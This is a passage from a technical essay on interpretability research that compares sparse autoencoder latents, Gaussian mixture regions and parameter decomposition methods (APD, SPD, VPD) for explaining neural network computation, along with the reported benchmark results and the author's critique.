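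The sparsity penalty encourages absorption, much as it encourages combined latents such as the one for "blue square". Suppose the activation for a word is p + c, where p is the direction for "begins with s" and c is the direction for a more specific property of the word. If the latent for the specific property learns p + c, it can reproduce the activation by itself, and the "begins with s" latent can stay off.

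This account assumes that the specific concept lies inside the broad one, but Zhang and colleagues found that the two can overlap without either containing the other. They studied 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 168,964 tokens made up of English letters. In one TopK SAE, the latent closest to "begins with s" missed 682 of the test tokens beginning with "s". On 306 of these, a latent for the letter sequence "st" activated in its place. Only 56 percent of the tokens that activated the "st" latent began with "s", and the others included "estanding" and "RestController".

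None of the 7,067 absorbing latents found across all the SAEs that showed absorption lay inside the region of the broad latent it replaced. This follows partly from the definition, since a latent counts as absorbing only if it fires where the broad one does not. More telling, about half the tokens that activated these latents did not begin with the letter.

The broad latents did not match the human concept closely either. For each letter in each SAE, Zhang and colleagues found the most specific latent that fired on at least 70 percent of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5 percent of these latents matched the concept well. More often, the latent seemed to respond to the letter anywhere near the start of the token. For example, the one for "b" also fired on "getBean". Some apparent absorption may therefore come from giving a latent a more precise label than its activations support.

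Relaxing the sparsity constraint reduces absorption but makes the latents for individual letters less specific. In the TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, when a more specific latent fired, the broad one also fired 41 percent of the time at K = 40 and 99 percent of the time at K = 640. At K = 640, however, the main latent for a typical letter fired on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters.

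Groups can't fix absorption, because adding a latent to an intersection can only remove inputs. Recovering "stasis" would take a union of the "s" and "st" latents, which is not a permitted unit. Large intersections can also miss much of the concept they are supposed to describe. If ten latents each fire on 90 percent of a concept and their misses are independent, all ten fire together on 35 percent of it.

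### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start with regions instead. They use a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s, which describes an activation x in region k as

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are a few directions along which activations in that region vary, z holds the coordinates along them, and ε is noise. The model assumes that z and ε are normally distributed, so each region is a Gaussian cloud stretched along its own directions. Its covariance is W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances shared by all regions.

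The regions have no hard edges. With π_k for the overall share of activations in region k, and N(x | μ_k, C_k) for the density of its cloud at x, the probability that x came from region k is

R_k(x) = π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

Given the region, the best estimate of the local coordinates is

ẑ = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹WᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ)

For example, take a region in the plane with centre (5, 3), a single direction (2, 0) and a noise variance of 1. The activation (7, 3.5) has a local coordinate of 0.8, and the model reconstructs it as (6.6, 3) and treats the remainder as noise.

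A region can directly describe a feature with several dimensions. For example, one region could cover the circle of weekdays. It would be centred in the middle of the circle and have two local directions, and a day's coordinates along them would give its position on the circle. Several flat regions could cover a longer curve. Rotating a region's local directions, which are the columns of W_k, leaves the model unchanged. No single column therefore has a fixed meaning, and the unit is the region together with the space its directions span.

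Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these models on activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The models had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. They trained each model on 100 million activations from the Pile, using k-means to place the initial centres and then adjusting all the parameters by gradient descent to make the activations as probable as possible. The largest models contain about 352,000 vectors, counting centres and local directions, which is more than the 65,000 and 131,000 latents in the SAEs they were compared with.

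These regions differ from the network's polytopes. The model is fitted to activations without using the next layer's neurons, so a region's border need not match any neuron's threshold. The borders are also usually curved, because neighbouring clouds have different shapes. Fitting the model to activations from different text could move the regions, whereas the polytopes depend only on the network's weights. The closest precedent is Black and colleagues' clustering of activations. A related method is k-means with a separate PCA in each group, which Budd and colleagues compared with SAEs.

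Some regions were broad and others were tied to a single word. In Llama, one covered film and book genres, and its local directions separated fantasy, television series and detective stories. Another centred on the word "National", with directions for sports leagues, government bodies and historic registers. Larger themes covered several regions. "Emotions", for example, included separate regions for happiness and surprise. In a sample of 670 regions, 61 percent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. To study a whole theme, a researcher still has to decide which regions belong together, as with clusters of polytopes or related SAE latents, though the distances between region centres offer some guidance.

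### How well did the regions work?

Shafran and colleagues first compared how much of each reconstruction people could interpret, weighting the parts by their size. The score was 96 percent for regions and 29 percent for SAEs. I would not read much into this gap, because the researchers tested the two methods differently.

Annotators evaluated a region's local offset by judging whether the activation shared a concept with its nearest neighbours, whereas a language model evaluated an SAE latent by judging whether an existing label fitted the context.

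The localization tests came from a public benchmark. The researcher picks out the part of an activation that is supposed to carry one variable, replaces it with the same part from another input, and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. Three of the tasks concern a place's continent, language or country, and the fourth, MCQA, concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For both SAEs and regions, a supervised procedure called desiderata-based masking (DBM) chose which parts to replace. The table also shows PCA, DBM used without either method, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the relevant directions from labelled examples. The scores are percentages.

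| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Regions | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
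| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

Regions outperformed SAEs on all eight tasks but did worse than DBM on three and DAS on six. On Llama's multiple-choice task, they also did worse than PCA.

The comparison with SAEs was uneven, however, because Shafran and colleagues trained new models with 25 to 250 regions on the benchmark's own training examples, while the SAEs were public ones trained on general text. A control experiment also casts doubt on whether the regions explain the mixture's performance. On the three geographical tasks, a single factor analyzer covering the whole space did as well as the mixture. On the multiple-choice task it scored only about 35 percent, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that local structure matters there. But PCA, which also uses one set of directions everywhere, scored above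 74 percent. The single analyzer may have scored low just because it had too few directions, since it had only as many as one region of the mixture.

The steering results are better evidence for regions. Polytopes gave researchers no obvious vector to add, but a Gaussian region has a centre to move towards:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k

where α sets how far the activation moves. Shafran and colleagues had the models continue the words "I think that", and a language model scored the results for fluency and for how well they expressed the intended concept. Moving towards region centres roughly doubled the median score of SAE latents on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, except in Llama's layer 8. The text was slightly less fluent. Simply prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method, as did a supervised steering method.

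The centres seem to work as points to move the activation towards, since adding a centre's vector instead, as one would with a latent, cut the average score on one Gemma layer from 0.24 to 0.124. But moving halfway to a centre also removes half of what the activation previously represented, which may be part of why it works. The supervised difference-in-means method, which the regions also beat in most settings, only added a vector, so a fairer control would move activations towards the average of labelled examples of the same concept.

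### A return to regions, or a larger dictionary?

Groups of latents extend the dictionary, since every boundary of a group comes from an SAE's encoder and the researcher only chooses which boundaries to use together. The mixture of factor analyzers comes closer to returning to regions, but its regions are like the clusters of Black and colleagues rather than their polytopes. It improves on those clusters by adding coordinates inside each region and a centre to steer towards.

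It also inherits their main weakness. The model normally explains an activation with one region and ten local coordinates, so the activation for a duck on a sunny day has to fall in a region for ducks, a region for sunny days, or one for the combination. Local directions could supply the missing feature, but the model learns them separately for each region, and a direction for sunshine in the duck region has no built-in connection to one in the boat region. Shafran and colleagues report that a local direction often promotes its usual topic even when added to an activation from outside its region, though they offer this only as an observation from examples. If it holds generally, regions could share many of their directions, and the model would look much more like a dictionary organised by region.

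Apollo Research considered both a theory that adds feature geometry to superposition and one that replaces superposition, and gave substantial weight to replacement. It argued that SAE latents might be a side effect of a space where distance reflects meaning. In such a space, sentences about blue boats will lie near other sentences about boats and near sentences about blue things, so any method that looks for clusters will find some, whether or not the network uses them. This argument applies at least as strongly to Gaussian regions and resembles Nanda's objection to the 2022 clusters.

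The results so far support adding to the dictionary more than replacing it. One set of directions was enough for the geographical variables, and single TopK latents usually matched a concept as well as any group did. But a plain dictionary doesn't record which latents belong to the same curve or surface, or where on it each one lies. The evidence for regions would be stronger if the jumps in output that Janiak and colleagues measured tended to fall on the borders between Gaussian regions, and did so more often than on the borders of k-means clusters. The regions would then reflect something the network does as well as how its activations are distributed.

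## Does decomposing the parameters avoid the choice?

Latents, groups of latents and Gaussian regions all describe activations, which are the results of a network's computation. The weights and nonlinear functions do the computing, so Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed decomposing the weights themselves in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The team, at Apollo Research, included Sharkey, who had helped develop both polytopes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

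They objected to dictionaries partly because the descriptions can become too long. If a layer applies one matrix to its input, that matrix describes the layer completely. But a transcoder trained on the layer can keep adding more specialised latents, each with more connections to describe, even though the layer is no more complicated. Training a dictionary to have few active latents also doesn't encourage sparse connections between latents in successive layers.

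Braun and colleagues started from the idea that a network needs only some of its mechanisms on any one input. A network might store a fact, such as that the sky is blue, across many neurons in several layers. They argue that a single vector in the space of all the network's weights would still hold that fact. Subtracting the vector from the weights should change the output on inputs that use the fact, but not on others. They call such a vector a parameter component.

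This also suggests a definition of "feature", which Elhage and colleagues had been unable to settle on. A feature would be a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism in the weights, so "cat or car" would count as a feature only if the network had a mechanism for that combination.

### Components that add up to the weights

The first version of the method is attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). If θ is the vector of all the network's weights and P_c is component c, APD looks for components such that

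θ ≈ Σ_c P_c

APD trains the components with three losses. The first penalises any difference between their sum and the network's real weights. For the second, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input, runs the network with only the k most influential components, and penalises any change in the output. The third penalises components whose matrices have high rank, because otherwise a single component containing the whole network could satisfy the first two perfectly.

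The pentagon network described at the start gives an example of a good decomposition. The network uses a matrix W both to compress its five features and to recover them, and W has one column for each feature. The natural decomposition has five components, each of which keeps one column of W and sets the other four to zero. The components add up to W, and each has rank one.

When only feature 1 is on, with value 1, the full network's readings after the bias and the ReLU are 0.69 and four zeros. Component 1 alone gives readings of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which the bias and the ReLU also turn into 0.69 and four zeros. The other four components contribute only interference, which the threshold removes.

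When features 1 and 3 are on together, the network wrongly outputs feature 2. Reproducing this error requires components 1 and 3, which write the activation, and component 2, which reads it. Component 2 is used even though feature 2 is absent, because the decomposition describes what the network does, including its mistakes.

Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, could find at most two components because W has only two rows. APD found all five. The mean max cosine similarity between its components and the true columns was 0.998, and 0.996 for a larger network with 40 features in 10 dimensions. But the components were only about 89 and 94 percent of the right length, which resembles the shrinkage in SAEs. Training was also brittle, and the five-feature case worked only after Braun and colleagues changed how they calculated the attributions.

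APD had similar success with a network that uses 50 neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. It found a component for each of the 100 functions, even when the neurons were spread over two layers, though some components also contained part of a second function.

APD could not scale much further. Each component has as many parameters as the network, so using 1,000 components for a network with 67 million weights would mean storing 67 billion numbers. The user also has to choose k in advance, and a poor choice gives poor components. Finally, APD uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component, and these estimates are only approximate.

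### Rank-one pieces and random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with all three problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

A subcomponent computes one number, V_c·x, from the layer's input x and writes that multiple of the vector U_c to the output. Storing it takes two vectors instead of a copy of the whole network. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, as the pentagon requires, and researchers can group subcomponents afterwards if a mechanism needs several.

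In place of gradients and a fixed k, SPD trains a causal importance function. For each subcomponent and input, this function outputs a number g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay fully on, and 0 means that turning it down by any amount should make no difference. SPD tests these predictions during training by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

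where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. The losses penalise differences between the masked network's output and the original output, both with every layer masked and with one layer masked at a time. A further loss penalises the sum of gᵖ for some positive power p, since the function could otherwise declare every subcomponent essential. As in APD, another keeps the sum close to the real weights.

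In the pentagon, when only feature 1 is on, turning component 2 down to m changes its reading from 0.31 to 0.31m. Adding the bias of −0.31 never gives a result above zero, so the output is the same for every m and an importance of 0 is correct.

The masks also discourage the kind of splitting seen in dictionaries. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional activation unchanged, and we split it into three subcomponents, d₁d₁ᵀ, d₂d₂ᵀ and d₃d₃ᵀ, where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. For the activation d₁, the first subcomponent alone gives the right output, so a test that used only the important subcomponents would accept this split. But the masks can also turn on the other two, which together add another half of d₁ and make the output 1.5 times too large. If only one of the other two is on, the output also points in the wrong direction.

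To check this in practice, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a matrix that copies its input into the middle of the pentagon network. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix. It used five for the features and two for the copying step, the fewest that can together copy a two-dimensional input, and left the rest close to zero. APD failed on this network. On the original pentagon, SPD's similarity score was 1.000, and its subcomponents had almost exactly the right length.

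SPD also overturned one of APD's findings. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, APD had split the matrix that reads the neurons into about 100 components, one per function. SPD produced 50 subcomponents that are nearly always in use together, which amounts to one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's answer was wrong because k was badly chosen. They also say they had not known beforehand which answer to expect, so they decided the "ground truth" for this matrix partly after seeing the decompositions.

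SPD was also sensitive to a setting, the strength of its penalty on importance. When the penalty was too strong, SPD too split this matrix into about one piece per function. The researchers had a reason to reject that result because the reconstruction was worse. They later found that the extra splitting mostly disappeared when they prevented masks from becoming negative.

### An adversary chooses the masks

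Christensen and Riggs used SPD to find attention circuits in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, and applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), half of whom worked at the interpretability company Goodfire, decomposed a whole language model for the first time. Their version of the method is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

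The main change in VPD is how it chooses the masks. Random masks test the average case and can miss a combination of masks that does serious damage. VPD keeps random masks in training but adds an adversary, an optimizer that searches for the values of r that change the output most. The training loss penalises that change. The adversary must use the same values of r for every text in a batch, so it cannot easily exploit a quirk of one text and has to find faults that affect many.

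Bushnaq and colleagues give a good example of what goes wrong without this requirement. For every training input, someone could invent a component that gives the right output on that input alone, then add one leftover component to make the total equal the weights. Each input would need only one component, but the result would be a lookup table that explains nothing about the network. Turning on the components that are supposed to be irrelevant exposes the problem.

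The same condition lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the network's output on one text, and another set explains its output on a second text, the two sets together should explain its output on both.

VPD also adds a penalty on how often a subcomponent is in use. A single rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated circuits, for example one that operates when V·x is strongly positive and one that operates when it is strongly negative. The importance penalty gives no reason to separate them, because one or the other would be in use just as often. The new penalty on a subcomponent that is fully important n times is

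n log₂(1 + n)

One subcomponent used 1,000 times incurs a penalty of 9,967, whereas two used 500 times each incur a total of 8,969, so training now favours separating them. Finally, VPD treats any difference between the subcomponents' sum and the real weights as an extra component with zero importance, so the network should work without it.

The causal importance function has grown from a tiny network for each subcomponent in SPD to an eight-layer transformer in VPD. The transformer reads all of the language model's hidden activations at every position in the text, including later ones, since a subcomponent may matter only for a later prediction. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that it has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model itself. The function determines which subcomponents an explanation mentions, even though it is not supposed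 to be part of the explanation. It gives researchers a number for how much a subcomponent matters on some text, but not the reason it matters.

### Results on a language model

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and the researchers trained it on the Pile. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and split the other 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 stayed alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical position in a text, 205 had an importance above zero.

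The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the percentage of the original run's total training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
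| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the 205 or so important subcomponents, the typical probability of the correct token is about 20 percent lower than in the original model. The critic of Sharkey's 2024 agenda had doubted that short explanations would recover more than 75 percent of the training compute. Only the version with every subcomponent switched on recovers that much, and it isn't a short explanation. Still, the results compare well with those of Gao and colleagues. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered about 10 percent of the training compute when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD replaced nearly all of a much smaller model.

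The adversarial tests were less encouraging. Bushnaq and colleagues let a new adversary turn down subcomponents that VPD had classed as unimportant, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones by KL divergence, which is zero when the two match. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimization, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. By the usual formula, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8. Turning down some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore change the model's predictions more than replacing them with uniform guesses would.

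Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness is not desirable. Under superposition, unused circuits still add a little interference, which normally cancels out. If 10,000 circuits each add a contribution of the same size with a random sign, the total is typically about 100 times one contribution. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions leaves a total of about 5,000 times one contribution, even though the decomposition may be good. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to changes that people might want to make, such as removing a model's knowledge of biology.

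I find this a convincing argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't show how much of the damage comes from interference and how much from faults in the decomposition, and the researchers don't know either. They suspect that much greater robustness is possible and are not sure the current decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations.

One of their case studies shows why the stricter test is still useful. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. A circuit of only 14 subcomponents predicted the bracket correctly when everything else was off, but failed completely under adversarial masks. They also used adversarial masks to find a larger circuit. With everything outside this circuit off, removing its second-layer attention outputs left the probability of the bracket close to 1. Removing the same subcomponents from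 the original model cut the probability from 0.547 to 0.015, so switching everything else off had hidden an essential part of the computation.

To test how easy the units were to interpret, the researchers showed a language model five passages, four of which activated the same unit, and asked it to identify the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as the latents of transcoders trained in the usual way, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They defend this cut-off by pointing out that the small importances contribute almost nothing to the model's predictions.

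### A fairer comparison with transcoders

In their main comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once. VPD increased the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active units, and this held under three ways of counting units. But VPD's training was much closer to this test, because it trains subcomponents to preserve the model's final output, while a transcoder normally learns to imitate one layer's output.

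When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD lost its clear lead. Which method did best then depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders. With the original model's activations, per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents increased the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

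However, the transcoders relied on the arrangement they were trained in. Some that increased the loss by 0.18 when they received clean activations increased it by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations with errors. Transcoders trained with the errors did badly on clean activations, presumably because they had learned to compensate for errors that were no longer there. VPD increased the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement.

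This stability is an advantage, because a faithful account of a layer should not depend on errors in the account of an earlier layer. But VPD was partly trained for it, since its masks exposed it to many partly disabled versions of the network. Nobody has yet compared VPD with transcoders trained with a similar range of disturbances.

### Does VPD find the network's own parts?

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents to test whether more would become active. The number that fired at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in every run, while the number of active transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

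They also looked for individual units that had split. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57 percent of the latents had at least two similar latents in a transcoder with about 32,000. For VPD, the figure was 2.7 percent between the smallest run and the largest. This is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems, because VPD's subcomponents had low similarity across runs in general, and a subcomponent with no close match in the other run cannot have two.

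The same weakness appears with different random seeds. The mean max cosine similarity between two runs was 0.52 for VPD's read vectors and 0.48 for its write vectors. Transcoders trained on the final output scored slightly lower, with 0.44 for the per-layer kind and 0.35 for the cross-layer kind, but transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 and 0.61 respectively. When whole subcomponents were compared instead of separate vectors, VPD scored only 0.28, though random starting values scored 0.01.

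So VPD finds a stable number of parts, but the parts themselves differ between seeds. The same inconsistency was one of the main reasons for doubting that SAEs find a network's own features, and it is a reason for doubt here too. Bushnaq and colleagues answer that there may be no single correct set of parts. They argue that networks learn easily because many different solutions work, and that the same network might have many equally faithful decompositions. That may be true, but then "the network's mechanisms" would have to mean one acceptable description among several.

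Choosing among those descriptions would require a measure of simplicity, and the researchers say they have no principled one. Rank is only a substitute, and Braun and colleagues noted that it depends on how the network is divided into layers, so a computation spread over three layers can have a higher rank than the same computation in one layer.

### Attention and editing

VPD's clearest advantage may be in attention layers, where dictionaries have been hard to apply. An attention layer has several heads, each of which decides how much information to take from every earlier position in the text. For this, it compares a vector called the query, from the current position, with a vector called the key, from the earlier one. If x and y are the activations at the two positions, and V and U are the read and write vectors of the subcomponents in the query and key matrices, a head's score before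 normalization is

Σ_{c,c′} (V_c·x)(U_c·U_c′)(V_c′·y)

where c runs over query subcomponents and c′ over key subcomponents, and each U includes only the part that belongs to that head. (The model also rotates the vectors to take account of the distance between the positions.) The score is therefore an exact sum over pairs of subcomponents, and researchers can study each pair separately.

One pair of subcomponents in the second layer makes the model attend to recent words. Both are important on nearly every token and spread across several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent words fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Someone studying single heads would have found the one with the strongest effect but might have overlooked the others.

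A more selective query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matters mainly when "it" or "there" comes earlier, because it needs a matching key. One key subcomponent responds to "it", and another mostly to "there". The model seems to use these pairs to detect constructions such as "it seems" and "there are". The detector is crude and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

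VPD has more trouble grouping subcomponents into larger mechanisms. Its clustering method groups subcomponents that are important at the same position in the text, so it can miss a mechanism whose key and query operate at different positions. The researchers rarely used the clusters, since most subcomponents made sense individually.

They also tried editing the model by hand. Several subcomponents in the third layer respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". The researchers replaced one subcomponent's write vector with a vector that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

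They compared the edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small low-rank change to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on ten examples had fewer side effects on the surrounding text than the manual edit, but more across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, it had fewer side effects on both. The researchers acknowledge that they chose emoticons because the model had subcomponents devoted to them. The experiment shows that someone can change a chosen behaviour by reading the weights and editing them, though ordinary training does it better when there are enough examples.

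Scale is another practical problem, because a model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for a particular kind of text, which would miss many of its subcomponents but might take much less compute.

### Polytopes also select parameters

Parameter decomposition has more in common with polytopes than its proponents' criticism of activations suggests. Within a polytope, a ReLU layer computes diag(s)(Wx + b), where the activation pattern s sets the rows of W and b for inactive neurons to zero. The pattern therefore already selects the parameters that the layer uses on an input.

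It can even be written as a parameter decomposition. If wᵢ is the row of weights for neuron i, and eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, then

W = Σᵢ eᵢwᵢᵀ

Each term has rank one, and the terms add up exactly to W. If we call a term important whenever its neuron is on, the rest can be turned down in any combination without changing the output. A negative sum multiplied by 0.5 is still negative, so the neuron stays off. The neuron decomposition therefore passes the adversarial test perfectly, which VPD does not. (The bias has to be turned down along with the weights. Otherwise, a neuron with a positive bias could switch on when its weights are removed.)

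Braun and colleagues reject a neuron-by-neuron description because it is too long and its parts are polysemantic, though they accept that it is perfectly accurate. They search for a different way to divide the same weights, and their method can leave out weights that a polytope description must include.

The two-neuron layer from the beginning computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Polytopes divide its weight matrix by rows, one for each neuron. If we divide the matrix by columns instead, subcomponent A reads x₁ and writes (1, 1), and subcomponent B reads x₂ and writes (1, −1).

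| Input (x₁, x₂) | Neurons on | Subcomponents needed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | second | A | (0, 0.5) |
| (2, 0) | both | A | (1, 2) |
| (2, 1) | both | A and B | (2, 1) |

The last two inputs lie in the same polytope but need different subcomponents. At (2, 0), x₂ is zero, so the weights that multiply it contribute nothing and can be removed, even though they belong to active neurons. A parameter decomposition can therefore be shorter than an activation pattern.

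The first two inputs need the same subcomponent but lie in different polytopes. They are also the two points that illustrated the original disagreement. The output changes direction between them because the first neuron switches on. A list of important subcomponents does not show this change, and neither does a list of active latents.

Decomposing the parameters therefore brings back both original units in another form. Every subcomponent has a read direction and a write direction, and the importance function divides inputs into those for which the subcomponent is needed and those for which it isn't. The method does avoid replacing the network's nonlinear functions with others. A transcoder latent uses its own threshold to remove interference, but a subcomponent has no threshold, so the network's own neurons still remove the interference.

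### What happens between the subcomponents?

If the neurons still perform the nonlinear computation, an explanation of the network has to cover it. The query, key and value matrices and the first matrix of each MLP are fairly easy to explain because they read the residual stream, which is a sum of what earlier subcomponents wrote, apart from normalization. The second matrix of an MLP is harder because it reads the neurons' outputs, and each neuron responds nonlinearly to everything the first matrix's subcomponents write to it.

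Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not explained this step. Their circuit diagrams use gradients to estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another. A reader cannot calculate the model's output from such a diagram without running the model, so the diagram shows how information flows but not what function each part computes.

The decomposition makes the remaining problem smaller. With 205 important subcomponents in 24 matrices, the average matrix has about nine in use at a time. If nine subcomponents feed a ReLU layer with 3,072 neurons, the layer's input varies in only nine dimensions, and the neurons' boundaries can divide that space into at most about 10²⁶ regions. In the full 768 dimensions, the limit is about 10⁷⁴⁹. This model uses GELU neurons, so its boundaries are blurred. Even 10²⁶ regions are far too many to label one by one, so an explanation still needs some rule about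 how the neurons respond.

Bushnaq and colleagues have theoretical reasons to expect fairly simple rules. A circuit that recalls the Eiffel Tower's city is unrelated to one that adds months, and the model would make mistakes if the two interfered at the same neurons. Training should therefore prevent that interference. They also suspect that subcomponents that interact strongly with many others would be hard to turn down without changing the output. That seems right for the unimportant subcomponents, since by definition they should not affect the neurons in any way that matters. It is much weaker evidence about how the important ones affect one another.

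To look for such interactions, the researchers measured how much two subcomponents in an MLP's first matrix overlap. Their measure is the product of two ratios, one for how strongly both subcomponents write to the same neurons and one for how strongly both are active on the same tokens. Both ratios are relative to the first subcomponent, so a subcomponent's score with itself is 1.

In the two-neuron layer, A and B write to both neurons with equal strength, so the first ratio is 1. On the input (2, 1), A reads 2 and B reads 1, so the second ratio is 2 × 1 / 2² = 0.5 for A and 2 × 1 / 1² = 2 for B. The interaction affects B more than A, because A has a larger influence on whether the neurons that B writes to are on.

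In the language model's first layer, most scores were far below 1. Many of the large ones were between subcomponents that the clustering method had already grouped, or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. The second layer had many more large scores. The researchers suspect that VPD partly failed there. It kept only 848 subcomponents alive in that layer, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the others.

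They call the measure crude, and it doesn't show whether an interaction changes the model's output. If the pattern holds, though, researchers could study the neurons in small blocks, each serving a few related subcomponents. They would still have to work out which neurons in each block switch on and when. A single rule about the neurons' phases was enough to work this out in the modular addition network, but no one has yet found such a rule for a block of subcomponents in a language model.
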